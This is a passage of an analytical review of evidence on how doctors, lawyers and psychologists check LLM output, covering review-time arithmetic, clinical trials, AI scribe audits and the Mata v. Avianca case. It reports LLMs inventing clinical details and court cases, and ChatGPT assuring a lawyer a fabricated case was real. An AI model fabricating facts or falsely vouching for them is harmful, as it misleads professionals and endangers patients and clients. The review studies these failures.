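Checking can also fall to someone other than the person using the AI. *Vibe Coding* cites data from Faros AI, a company that tracks the work of 22,000 programmers. By May 2026, individual programmers were still producing more with AI, but the time spent reviewing proposed changes and the number of bugs per programmer had both grown several times faster than their output. A company's data on its own customers are weaker evidence than a randomized trial, and other things may have changed at these firms. But if colleagues do the extra reviewing, timing only the person who uses the AI will leave out that work.

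### Nearly two hours of review per task

*GDPval* (2025), a test by OpenAI, compares the work of AI models with that of industry experts on realistic professional tasks, 220 of which OpenAI has published. Lijo uses its figures to calculate how much time a professional could save while still reviewing all of the AI's work. On the published tasks, an expert takes an average of 404 minutes to do the work by hand and 109 minutes to review a finished version. GPT-5 produces a version in about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred it to the expert's in 39% of cases.

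How much faster the work gets depends on what the expert does with the draft:

| What the expert does | Average minutes | Speed compared with working by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews one draft and redoes the task if the draft isn't good enough | 360 | 1.12 times as fast |
| Reviews new drafts until one is good enough | 291 | 1.39 times as fast |
| Reviews one draft, which is always good enough | 113.5 | 3.56 times as fast |
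| Uses the draft without reviewing it | 4.5 | 90 times as fast |

The first two rows assume that a draft is good enough only if graders preferred it to the expert's work. In the first, the expert spends 113.5 minutes getting and reviewing the draft and, in 61% of cases, another 404 minutes doing the task by hand. In the second, the expert needs an average of about 2.6 drafts (1/0.39) at 113.5 minutes each. The speeds in both rows are OpenAI's own estimates. The last row accounts for OpenAI's announcement that leading models were roughly 100 times faster than experts.

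The third row is Lijo's upper limit. If the expert reviews every draft for 109 minutes, GPT-5 can make the work at most about 3.6 times as fast, even if it never makes a mistake. A model that answered instantly would raise the limit only to 3.7, while halving the review time would raise it to 6.8. A more accurate model could bring the expert closer to the limit, but only quicker review can raise it by much.

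The same reasoning applies to the psychologist. If she needs 30 minutes to write a summary of her patient's month and 20 minutes to check an LLM's summary for omissions by reading all the notes, the LLM can make her at most one and a half times as fast. She can go faster only if she reads less or finds a quicker way to check.

OpenAI measured the 109 minutes while experts graded finished work, not during ordinary work. Lijo uses this figure as a stand-in for review time, but judging how good a report is may take more or less time than making sure it is safe to send to a client. OpenAI's calculation also assumes that reviewers never miss an error, so we can't tell how many errors would remain after 109 minutes. An expert who spent ten minutes on each review and accepted every draft would appear to work almost 28 times as fast, however many errors got through.

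### Easy to check, or hardly checked?

Low perceived effort is just as hard to interpret as a short review. Lee and colleagues list four possible reasons why people said thinking critically took less effort with AI. They may have thought just as critically with the AI's help, handed some of the thinking over to it, thought less critically, or confused the effort of thinking critically with the effort of the whole task. An employer would welcome the first and worry about the third, but both could produce the same rating.

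More confidence in the AI was associated with less perceived effort on five of the six activities, most strongly for evaluation. Perhaps people were confident in the AI on tasks where its output was easy to check, or perhaps their confidence gave them a reason not to check. The survey can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't record what anyone checked.

Workload questionnaires such as the NASA-TLX don't measure how well people check. In Irons and colleagues' fact-checking trial, people who read an LLM's explanation rated their workload almost the same as people who read three passages from the source, but caught only half as many wrong answers. Time doesn't reliably measure effort either. Some of the programmers in METR's trial found the work less tiring with AI, although the programmers as a group took longer with it on average.

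Employers and researchers can separate easy checking from little checking if they collect two more kinds of data alongside the workload ratings. A log of which sources each person opened shows whether they had a chance to compare the output with anything. An audit, in which people review output with known errors, shows how many they catch. Imagine four psychologists who each review summaries containing ten known errors and all report the same low workload:

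| Source notes opened | Errors caught, of 10 | Likely reason for the low workload |
|---|---|---|
| For most statements | 9 | Checking was easy |
| For few statements | 1 | She did little checking |
| For most statements | 1 | She skimmed the notes, or couldn't recognize the errors |
| For few statements | 9 | She already knew the patients well, or the errors were obvious |

The audit is needed to tell the first psychologist from the third, who opened the notes but got little from them, and the log is needed to tell the third from the second. The second might catch more errors if she had more time or a better reason to look, while the third may need training or a clearer display of the evidence. The audit should also record each psychologist's false alarms.

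All three measurements have to come from the same people. In a hypothetical clinic, ten psychologists check thoroughly, rate their workload at 70 out of 100 and catch 80% of errors. Ten others barely check, rate their workload at 20 and catch 10%. The clinic's average workload is 45 and its average detection rate is 45%. A second clinic, where all twenty psychologists make a moderate effort and catch a little under half the errors, would have the same averages. But the first clinic needs to find out why half its staff barely check, while the second needs to make checking more effective for everyone.

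The workload question should cover only the review. If a psychologist rates the whole job of producing a summary, her relief at not having to write it may hide how tiring it was to check. She should answer right after the review, before she learns how many errors she missed. Because people may check more carefully during an audit they know about, the clinic should also compare the audit log with logs from ordinary weeks. If she opens the notes for most statements during the audit but for few in an ordinary week, her detection rate in the audit shows how many errors she can catch when she checks closely rather than how many she usually catches.

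Sullivan and colleagues' study of database queries came close to this design, with screen recordings, workload ratings and graded solutions from the same people. But it didn't measure how many of ChatGPT's errors they missed, and the participants weren't doing their own jobs. The hospital survey and METR's trial covered people's own work, but the survey had no logs or audit, and the trial had recordings but didn't count the AI errors the programmers missed.

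## Evidence from hospitals and courts where the tools are in use

Hospitals and courts keep the documents that professionals sign, so researchers can look for an LLM's mistakes in finished work. Researchers also need the LLM's draft and the source material to tell how many mistakes the professional caught, and few studies have had all three.

### Made-up statements and misread abbreviations

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial at a children's emergency department. The researchers posted the study on the preprint server medRxiv in October 2026. They randomly assigned 153 children to receive either discharge papers that staff assembled from standard templates or papers that an open LLM on the hospital's own computers drafted for a doctor to review. The analysis covers 117 children, 58 of them with LLM drafts.

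| Error in the LLM's draft | Number found | Doctor removed or corrected it | Still there after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement with no support in the chart | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

In total, 20 of these 44 errors (45%) went uncorrected, or about one for every three drafts. We don't know how many of them were in the papers that families took home. Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the doctors' final records as seriously consequential, but with only 58 LLM drafts, that result is still consistent with a serious error in up to one record in 20. Families understood the discharge information about equally well in both groups.

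The gap between the two detection rates is probably not due to chance, even with 22 errors of each kind. A made-up statement may stand out because the doctor remembers nothing like it. A misread abbreviation replaces something that is in the chart, so the doctor expects a sentence there. Emergency doctors presumably know their own department's shorthand, which suggests that many overlooked the mistake rather than lacked the knowledge to recognize it.

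A smaller study from South Korea fits the first half of this result. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* audited 50 LLM drafts and found one invented procedure, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft deleted it, and the least experienced of the six left it in.

The same audit found six omissions, but the six physicians left out the same items in 21 of the 36 notes they wrote by hand for those patients. The missing details were probably unimportant, and counting them as the LLM's failures would hold it to a standard that the physicians often didn't meet.

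### Edits are not corrections

Doctors in the children's trial edited 48 of the 58 LLM drafts, but nearly half of the known errors remained. A hospital that tracked only edits would have concluded that the doctors were reviewing carefully.

Most of what a doctor changes may have nothing to do with errors. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, compared drafts and edited versions of 30,000 American clinical notes. The drafts came from an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and writes the note. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that nothing in the model's input supported. A doctor might add a test result that arrived after the visit, for example, or something the patient said in the corridor. Such an edit improves the note without correcting a mistake. (All the researchers had ties to Abridge, which makes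 AI scribes, and they used an LLM to identify the edits.)

Many other edits are a matter of taste. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* describes clinicians turning paragraphs into bullet lists and moving a patient's surgical history to another heading. They also changed names, drug doses and details of tests, where a small slip can alter the meaning. Comparing the draft with the signed note can show that a doctor changed a dose from 50 to 25 milligrams, but you need the source to tell whether the LLM got it wrong.

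Leaving a draft unchanged is equally ambiguous. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026) reports on a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. In editing data for 960 notes, the physicians signed 14.9% without changing a word. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another.

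The physicians also rated 356 of their own notes and found significant errors in 19, or 5.3%. If the 143 unedited notes had errors at the same rate, seven or eight went into the record with a significant error. The real number may well be lower, because physicians had more reason to leave a good draft unedited. It may also be higher, because a physician who overlooked an error when signing a note could overlook it again when rating the note.

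Clinicians seem to choose the better drafts when they are free to ignore the others. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) examined 1,570 LLM-drafted replies to patients' messages, of which clinicians used only 132. An automated checker found an average of 0.27 errors per draft in the drafts they used and 0.69 in those they discarded. The discarded drafts more often failed to answer the patient's question, greeted the patient by the wrong name or included another patient's data.

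Some less visible faults, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts that clinicians used. This is only weak evidence that clinicians screen out obvious errors and keep subtle ones, which would be worrying. The largest increase was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two drafts among 132 messages.

### One note in three, or nearly all of them

We would know more about what doctors miss if we knew how many errors the drafts contain. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes and audited the 565 resulting notes. The consultations were published research dialogues, scripts written for the study and recordings with actors playing patients, so no doctor had reviewed or signed the notes.

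Claude Opus 5 first searched the notes for possible errors and kept 5,898 it rated as important. Two models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, then checked each one against the transcript, with instructions to reject it if the note could reasonably be defended. A third model broke ties. This left 618 errors, with at least one in 31.3% of the notes. Excluding invented patient identities and dates, which a hospital's own system would often have filled in, the figure falls to 24.8%.

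Errors were concentrated in areas including allergies and medication. Two of the scribes also wrote up physical examinations for telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note had an examination section describing the patient's rash.

Fox and colleagues then reviewed a fifth of the notes again to see how much the count depended on the reviewer:

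| Reviewer and instructions | Result |
|---|---|
| Strict instructions | 9.3% of possible errors confirmed |
| Lenient instructions | 79.0% of possible errors confirmed |
| Claude Opus 5 alone, strict | 27.8% of notes with an error |
| GPT-5.5 alone, strict | 54.8% of notes with an error |

The share of the same notes with at least one confirmed error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how strictly errors were confirmed. The 28% figure is probably too low. Two clinicians who checked samples without knowing the models' verdicts agreed with 32 of the 33 confirmed errors, but they also judged all 13 rejected errors in the samples to be genuine. Fox and colleagues picked those 13 from the rejected errors that the models rated as important, so the 13 don't represent all the rejections.

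Differences in how audits count errors explain much of their disagreement. The physicians in Taylor and colleagues' study reported errors in 5.3% of notes, about a sixth of Fox and colleagues' figure, but they counted only errors they noticed and considered significant. The two studies counted omissions in a similar way and got similar results. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, and Taylor and colleagues' physicians reported them in 18%.

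A doctor checking a scribe's note has an advantage over the psychologist checking a summary of a whole month. The doctor saw the patient an hour ago, so she can remember that an examination described in the note never happened.

### Whether the signed note ends up worse

Notes that doctors write themselves contain errors too. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier estimates of at least one error and four omissions per human-written note. Fox and colleagues mention a comparison by a scribe vendor that found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. They remark that when a standard flags a fifth of physicians' notes, the results partly reflect the standard itself. Still, if the raters applied it equally to both, the AI notes did worse.

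*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* compared summaries of patients' hospital stays after editing, which can show whether review removes that difference. Residents edited summaries by physicians and by an LLM, and senior physicians then rated the results. The LLM's drafts were 25% longer, yet the residents made over 20% fewer edits to them. The senior physicians rated the edited versions about equal in overall quality and the LLM-based ones as more complete. But they also found slightly more made-up content in the LLM-based versions, a difference of about one point on a ten-point scale.

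Most of that content was minor, and the raters blamed much of it on awkward wording and events in the wrong order. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer tends to leave some errors in a draft that they wouldn't have made themselves. Whether a more complete summary is worth those errors depends on how serious they are and what problems the added completeness prevents.

### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

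*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined GPT-4o's advice to clinicians at 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi between July and September 2024. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but aren't physicians. The clinicians entered their notes and could press a button for feedback, which they did in 47% of consultations. A panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 consultations, comparing the clinician's first notes, the LLM's response and the final notes.

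The panel found hallucinations in 50 responses (3.4%). The most common cause that the panel could identify was the LLM misreading an abbreviation or a drug name, the kind of error that doctors in the children's trial usually missed. For example, the LLM took "FGC" to mean female genital circumcision when the clinician had meant "fair general condition".

Potentially harmful advice was more common than hallucination. The panel judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained such advice, most often recommending an inappropriate drug. Clinicians appeared to follow it fully in 25 of these cases and partly in 42, so 58% of the harmful recommendations appeared at least in part in the final notes. Clinicians didn't act on the other 48. Follow-up found no patients injured by the recommendations.

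Clinicians made no changes in response to the LLM in 62% of all consultations, so they weren't simply following it. They also ignored a lot of good advice. The panel had safety concerns about the clinician's first notes in 547 cases, and the LLM's feedback reduced the risk in only 118 of them (22%).

Agweyu and colleagues describe this as clinicians adopting harmful advice more readily than helpful advice, but the comparison may exaggerate the difference. Of the 115 harmful responses, 37 were harmful because the LLM left out an important possible diagnosis. A clinician who also hadn't thought of that diagnosis would leave it out of the final notes and appear to have followed the LLM. A clinician who had already chosen the wrong drug before reading the LLM's recommendation for it would also appear to have followed the advice. In such cases the LLM failed to correct a mistake but didn't cause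 it.

Even with that allowance, the clinicians didn't reliably filter out harmful advice. The tool reduced risk in 118 cases and harmful advice appeared in the final notes in 67, so it may have done more good than harm. However, the panel didn't weigh the benefits against the harms.

### Notes that a classifier couldn't tell apart

Doctors in a large Chinese trial don't seem to have copied what an LLM wrote. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. It then writes the specialist a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial involved 111 specialists at two hospitals and 2,069 patients, two-thirds of whom used PreA. The specialists spent 15 seconds on average reading each report, and consultations were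 about a minute and a quarter shorter.

Tao and colleagues were concerned that specialists might adopt the PreA report without thinking for themselves. They tested whether a classifier could tell which clinical notes came from consultations with a report. It did about as well as random guessing, with an F1 score of 0.57 (a measure that combines the share of those notes it found with the share of its picks that were right). There was also no detectable difference in any single part of the notes, such as the diagnosis or the treatment plan.

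If the specialists had pasted in PreA's text, their notes would have shared its phrasing and level of detail, which a classifier should have detected. The result is therefore good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how many of PreA's errors the specialists caught. Suppose that five of 100 reports suggest a wrong but plausible diagnosis. If one group of doctors accepted all five and wrote them down in their own words, while another group corrected all five, both would produce 100 ordinary-looking notes, and a classifier would have little chance of telling the two sets apart.

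The reports and the notes also mostly agreed. On diagnosis, they agreed in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in at most 5.7%, and in the rest the doctor had left the field blank. When the doctor did record a diagnosis, it therefore matched the report at least 92% of the time. PreA may usually have been right, or the doctors may have deferred to it. To separate these explanations, researchers could let PreA interview every patient but withhold half of the reports from the doctors. If doctors agreed with the withheld reports as often as with the ones they saw, deference couldn't explain the agreement.

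The specialists could check the report against what the patient then told them, but these conversations averaged just over three minutes.

### Low effort at Duke

Hospitals can now log nearly everything clinicians ask of an LLM. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, which answers questions about a patient's record at Duke University's hospitals. Each claim in an answer has a citation that links to the note or measurement it came from. Over 11 months, 2,635 people used Scout for 80,465 tasks, most often summaries.

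In May 2026, 100 users reported low workloads in a survey based on the NASA-TLX. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated mental demand at 20, effort at 36 and frustration at 25, and their own performance at 72. Many respondents were enthusiasts who had sought out the tool before the general launch, and two-thirds expected it to reduce their burnout.

Yeh and colleagues didn't link the ratings to the task logs, so we can't tell whether the answers were easy to check or the users hardly checked them. A record of who clicked on the citations would help settle this.

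Some evidence suggests that Scout rarely makes the simplest kind of error, fabricating a claim. In an earlier trial, reviewers examined 187 of its claims and found none fabricated, which would put the true rate below about 2%. During testing in April 2026, however, clinicians noticed a harder kind of error. The model sometimes misread how a doctor's note described a drug dose and added up the amounts wrongly. The total looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could see that it was wrong.

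A citation would not necessarily have exposed this error, because the note it pointed to was real and did describe the dose. Duke fixed the problem by forbidding Scout to calculate doses and having it copy the original wording instead. That removes the error and makes the answer easier to check, since the reader only has to compare two pieces of text. Duke found the problem before the task went into clinical use. But users had saved 752 prompts for reuse by the end of the study, and only two had gone through the health system's full approval process. For prompts that people saved for themselves, the rules relied on the user to check the output each time.

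### A court case that nobody could find

Lawyers have cited many cases invented by LLMs in court filings. These should be the easiest LLM errors to catch, because looking up a case takes a minute or two and requires no judgment about the law.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline in New York over a knee injury from a serving cart. The airline asked the court to dismiss the suit because the time limit for suing had passed. Steven Schwartz, one of the passenger's lawyers, used ChatGPT to research a reply and cited several cases that ChatGPT had made up. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the reply without checking the cases and filed it on 1 March 2023.

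Two weeks later, the airline's lawyers told the court they couldn't find most of the cases. The judge, Kevin Castel, ordered LoDuca to provide copies. In late April, LoDuca filed what looked like excerpts from the decisions, but ChatGPT had written those too. In June, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each real judge named as an author of a fake decision. He made clear he would have seen the matter differently if they had admitted the problem when the airline first raised it.

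Schwartz had looked for one of the cases and failed to find it. He told the court that he assumed it was unpublished or hard to access, because it hadn't occurred to him that ChatGPT could make up a case. He had also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real and got the reply that it was.

The check was quick and Schwartz partly carried it out, but he misread the result. A failed search is evidence of a fake only to someone who considers a fake possible. In Lijo's terms, Schwartz's estimate of the error rate was close to zero, and at zero even a one-minute check isn't worth making. LoDuca's mistake was to rely on a colleague of many years and sign without the second look that his signature was supposed to guarantee.

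Few lawyers can now be unaware that chatbots invent cases, so ignorance is a weaker explanation for recent filings that contain them. A lawyer may know the general risk and still trust a particular tool or answer, like the academic who found that one quotation was genuine and stopped looking up the others. Time pressure matters too, because checking forty citations at a minute each takes most of an hour.

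### What a list of cases leaves out

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-fabricated material. It had more than 500 entries by November 2025. These cases show that the problem didn't end with *Mata*, but they can't be used to measure how often lawyers fail to check AI output.

Nobody knows how many filings people have prepared with an LLM, so we can't calculate a rate. 500 known cases would be one in 100 if there were 50,000 such filings, but one in 10,000 if there were five million. A rising count may mean that lawyers have become more careless, that more of them use LLMs, or that opponents and judges have started looking up every citation.

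The list also omits lawyers who deleted an invented case before filing and those whose invented cases went unnoticed. Many entries involve people who represented themselves and had no professional training in checking citations, so the total overstates the number of lawyers involved.

The selection also affects which kinds of error the database contains. An opponent who can't find a cited case can easily show this to the judge. A real case that doesn't support the argument is harder to spot, and because lawyers also misread precedents without AI, a court may never learn that an LLM was involved. The database therefore over-represents the errors that are easiest to verify, which may not be the ones lawyers miss most.

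Hospital incident reports have the same weakness. Researchers in the children's trial found 20 missed errors in 58 drafts because they looked for them, and none was serious enough to make a complaint likely.

### Being sued for disagreeing

The person who signs a court filing is responsible for its contents, whoever or whatever wrote it. This gives lawyers a clear reason to check, and any sanction usually follows within months. Responsibility is less settled in medicine. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association, the largest physicians' group in the United States, wants physicians, developers and healthcare organizations each to be responsible for their own part. In November 2026 the association also called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients, according to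 *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026).

Fear of being sued could make doctors check AI output more, but it could also make them defer to it. *Docs' AI risk* (Bettelheim and Owens 2026), published by Axios on 23 November 2026, reports on researchers who presented malpractice scenarios to mock juries. The results suggest that a doctor who disagrees with an AI is more likely to lose the case. The article points to a widespread assumption that the AI is never wrong. The effect on real verdicts is uncertain, because mock jurors read a short scenario instead of sitting through weeks of testimony, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. Doctors may still respond to the risk if they believe in it.

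An invented example shows how this could distort a decision. A doctor thinks an AI's advice has a 40% chance of being right and her own plan a 60% chance. The patient will sue if the choice turns out to be wrong, and juries find against doctors who followed the AI in 30% of cases and against doctors who overruled it in 70%. Following the AI gives her an 18% chance of losing a lawsuit (60% × 30%) and overruling it gives her a 28% chance (40% × 70%), so she is legally safer following advice she thinks is probably wrong. If juries treated both mistakes alike, overruling the AI would be safer for both her and the patient.

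Juries also see a skewed sample of disagreements between doctors and AI. When a doctor overrules bad AI advice and the patient recovers, there is no lawsuit. The disagreements that reach court are mostly ones where the AI was right, or at least looks right afterwards, which could reinforce the assumption that doctors shouldn't contradict it.

The effect of a liability shield would depend on what it covered. If it protected doctors only when they had followed an AI product's advice, deferring to the AI would become even safer for them, while the risk of overruling it would stay the same. Doctors would also have less reason to look for the AI's errors, because they would risk less by missing them. A shield for doctors who could show that they had compared the advice with the patient's record, whether or not they then followed it, would reward checking.

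## Studies of LLM tools for mental health clinicians

A psychologist who doubts an LLM's explanation of a patient's low mood can't check it the way a lawyer can look up a cited case, or a doctor can order another blood test to check an AI's diagnosis of kidney failure. Most of what she knows comes from the patient, and another competent psychologist could explain the same story differently. Research groups have tested several LLM tools for this work. We can learn from their studies what clinicians think of the tools and how fast they work with them, but much less about whether they notice when a tool is wrong.

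### When the patient's account is the only evidence

Suppose a summary describes the patient as feeling hopeful in the second week. A clinician can use the session notes to confirm that he said he felt hopeful, but not that he actually felt that way. His questionnaire can't confirm this either, because its answers also come from him. If he plays down his symptoms in the session, he may do the same on the form, and the two will match.

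The notes are also incomplete, because the psychologist left out whatever seemed unimportant at the time. A transcript would contain the patient's exact words, but an LLM working from it would still lack his tone and expression. Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025), in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, point out that clinicians rely on such cues for things a patient is unwilling or unable to put into words.

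Unlike a reader of old records, the psychologist can check by asking the patient. He can tell her in a few seconds whether he had a panic attack at work. His account of why his mood fell is less reliable, because people often don't know, and he may agree with whatever cause she suggests.

### Four readings of the same interviews

Even experts' answers to questions of meaning may not be a fixed standard. *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder* (Moskalewicz, Sterna and colleagues, 2025) compared human and LLM readings of life-story interviews with 24 hospital patients. People with borderline personality disorder often have an unstable sense of self and intense, changeable emotions. Researchers had already described 12 themes in the interviews, which total about 150,000 words. Moskalewicz and colleagues then gave three LLMs the same interviews and research questions,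 along with a description of the lead researcher's background and biases.

| | Researchers | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 Opus | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themes described | 12 | 7 | 11 | 5 |
| Length in words | 2,031 | 681 | 412 | 220 |
| Researchers' themes fully covered | – | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Experts' average rating, from 1 to 5 | 4.56 | 4.21 | 3.68 | 2.65 |
| Agreement among the experts (1 is perfect) | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

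Claude covered 58% of the researchers' themes, but 42% is not its error rate, because the researchers' own list was incomplete. Each model also described something the researchers had missed but considered insightful when they reread the interviews. For example, Claude described how patients experienced emotions as physical forces, and Gemini described their longing for a normal life. Treating the researchers' list as the ground truth would have meant counting these observations as mistakes.

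The four experts' measured agreement was lowest for the human analysis, but this is partly an artifact of the statistic, because they mostly gave that analysis a 4 or a 5. Two of the experts had written the human analysis and knew which one it was, which may have raised its ratings. The other two didn't know at first that AI was involved. When they learned that it was, they ranked GPT-4o's and Claude's analyses as likely to be AI, but not Gemini's.

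Moskalewicz and colleagues also showed individual themes to 115 members of the public, who hadn't read the interviews, and asked how well each title matched its description. Claude's themes scored highest, at 4.17 out of 5, and the researchers' scored 3.95. A title can match its description even if the theme describes something no patient said, so these scores don't show whether the themes were accurate. The experts had to read all the interviews to judge whether the themes were faithful to what the patients said, and the evaluation took them dozens of hours.

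Treatment has the same problem. In *PsychBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 16 LLMs on 300 real psychiatric cases from three Chinese hospitals. They judged medication recommendations against the drugs that had worked for the patient. On average, a model's first choice matched in only 10.6% of cases, but they acknowledge that other drugs might have worked too. The mismatches therefore include both bad recommendations and reasonable alternatives, and nobody can tell them apart without trying the recommended drugs on the patient.

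Experts who can't agree on the right interpretation may still agree that a particular one is wrong. Two psychologists with different theories of depression would both reject an explanation that puts the cause after the effect, or one that depends on an event the patient denies. Researchers could plant such errors and measure how often experts catch them, but they would learn little about subtler misreadings, which may be more common.

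### The likely reading and the unusual patient

Garcia and colleagues argue that LLMs have a particular weakness in psychiatry. An LLM generates responses that are statistically typical of its training text, and these suit people who mean and understand things in the usual way. Psychiatric patients are more likely to mean or understand things differently. In one example, a user tells a chatbot that a cartel is after him and asks what to do. Advice to call the police or hide would be sensible for most people who write this, but it could strengthen a delusion in a patient with paranoid schizophrenia. Garcia and colleagues think that better prompts and further training can reduce this problem but not remove it.

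They are writing about patients who talk to chatbots. A patient is less likely to misunderstand the output when it goes to a psychologist, but the LLM still has to interpret what the patient said. For example, a patient might tell his psychologist, "I've slept four hours a night all week and I've never felt better." Most people who say this are describing a good week, but for someone with bipolar disorder it may be the start of a manic episode.

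Suppose 2% of all people who make a certain remark are becoming manic, but 40% of those in a bipolar clinic who make it are. An LLM that always summarizes the remark as "improved mood" is right 98% of the time in general and 60% in the clinic. A developer who tested it only on the general population would not find out that it is less accurate in the clinic.

The LLM in this example is cruder than it needs to be. If the record mentions bipolar disorder, the most likely reading changes, and a good LLM should change its summary to match. Clinicians also reason from what is usual, and a psychologist who mostly treats depression may miss mania for the same reason. The argument therefore doesn't show that LLMs do worse than clinicians with unusual patients. It is strongest when the deciding fact isn't in the record, perhaps because nobody has diagnosed the patient yet or because the sign was his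 rapid speech. The psychologist who met him then has information the LLM lacks, but she is least likely to question a summary that gives the usual reading.

The error analysis in PsychBench partly fits the argument. A third of the models' medication errors were treatments that conflicted with the patient's current condition, often antidepressants for patients with pronounced manic or psychotic symptoms. Antidepressants are the usual treatment for depression and can make mania worse. But the models' input included records of these patients' symptoms, so the errors may have come from missing a detail in a long text or from a lack of knowledge about treatment guidelines.

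Garcia and colleagues rely on hypothetical patients. A better test would use pairs of records that differ in a single fact, such as a manic episode ten years ago. Researchers could see whether the LLM's analysis changes and, when it doesn't, whether clinicians notice.

### Two simulated patients, six minutes each

The study closest to the psychologist's situation is *MIND* (Zou, Ryu and colleagues, 2026). MIND is a dashboard that combines a patient's session notes and transcripts, questionnaire scores, and data from a phone or wristband. Five clinicians helped design it. They preferred text to charts, wanted every statement to link back to the data, and warned that they often have only about five minutes to review a patient before a session.

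The software first runs statistical tests on the numbers to find trends, outliers and changes since the last session. Fixed templates turn most of the results into sentences, for example that average sleep fell between two periods. GPT-4.1 also searches the data for extremes and differences, using a tool that looks up the actual values. The model then combines several findings into an "insight" of fewer than 15 words, which describes what happened and what it implies about the patient. Clicking the insight opens a panel with the charts and passages it is based on.

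Sixteen licensed clinicians, including psychiatrists, counsellors and psychologists, tried MIND and a comparison dashboard called FACT. They imagined they were about to see a patient for the fourth time, a month after the last session. They had six minutes with each dashboard to review a simulated patient, and then summarized the patient's condition aloud. Zou and colleagues created the simulated patients by combining students' phone and wristband data, training videos and mock interviews.

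| Clinicians' average rating, from 1 to 7 | MIND | FACT | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals hidden insights | 5.75 | 3.93 | Yes |
| Supports clinical decisions | 5.68 | 4.62 | Yes |
| Could save time | 6.25 | 4.69 | Yes |
| Clinically relevant | 6.13 | 6.13 | No |
| Trustworthy | 5.93 | 5.87 | No |
| Easy to interpret | 5.63 | 5.13 | No |

All 16 clinicians preferred MIND to FACT. Both used the same GPT-4.1 pipeline, so the study doesn't compare AI with no AI. FACT showed each kind of data on a separate tab and left clinicians to connect them, while MIND connected them in a narrative. Clinicians thus gave higher marks for insight to the version that did more interpreting. They may have been right to, but the ratings don't measure whether the interpretations were correct.

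Zou and colleagues planted no errors in MIND's output. Two of the clinicians who had helped design MIND reviewed batches of its output and asked for changes until both approved, so there may have been few mistakes to find. If so, a clinician who believed every word would have come away with a mostly accurate picture. The study therefore measured how good the output seemed, and we can't calculate a detection rate from it.

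NASA-TLX workload scores didn't differ significantly either. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians kept control of their decisions with both dashboards, but workloads could just as well be similar because clinicians checked little in either one.

Four clinicians said that being able to open the underlying data made them trust MIND more. One would generally trust the AI "as long as I can check the raw data myself". Zou and colleagues thought two others trusted it too much, including one who said, "I trust AI fully." Trusting the AI on the condition that the data can be checked is safer than trusting it fully only if the clinician does check, and someone may feel reassured by a link without ever clicking on it. Zou and colleagues write that most of the clinicians checked the raw data but don't report how many insights each one opened.

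The participants also liked AI more than most clinicians probably do. Their average score on a scale of attitudes towards AI was 8.06 out of 10, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the ratings.

Researchers could easily adapt MIND to test whether clinicians detect errors. They could replace one insight in half of the reviews with a statement that its own charts contradict, then record which clinicians open the panel and which leave the error out of the spoken summary. They could also delete an important insight and record who fails to notice.

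### What a click on the evidence can show

Zou and colleagues warn that GPT-4.1 can introduce errors when it rewrites facts or combines unrelated ones. Drill-down, the ability to open the data behind a statement, works well for catching rewriting errors. A clinician who reads that a patient's sleep is getting worse can see the mistake in seconds if the chart below is flat.

The panel works less well when the LLM has selected the wrong facts to combine, because it mainly displays those facts. An insight attributing low mood to poor sleep would lead to accurate charts of both. The clinician would see the patient's separation from his wife only if the LLM had selected it or if the clinician read the rest of the notes. MIND includes the full notes in the panel and highlights the passages it used. Highlighting makes it faster to confirm that a passage exists, but it may also draw attention away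 from the sentence next to it.

Clinicians disagreed about how much raw material a tool should hold. Two worried about the confidentiality of full transcripts, and one of them said a leak could change a patient's life. A third found transcripts too wordy to use in daily practice.

When a statement contains a calculation, the reader also needs to see how the software got the number. *GLOSS* (Choube, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares two LLM systems that answer questions about phone and wristband data. One retrieves text descriptions of the data and reasons from them. The other, also called GLOSS, writes and runs code on the raw data. When asked how many steps someone had taken while connected to Wi-Fi, the retrieval system answered 419, the sum of three figures it listed (83, 298 and 38). A clinician who checked only the addition would have confirmed this total, but it was wrong. The system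 had mistaken "not connected" for the name of a network and had missed most of the steps. GLOSS answered 9,325.

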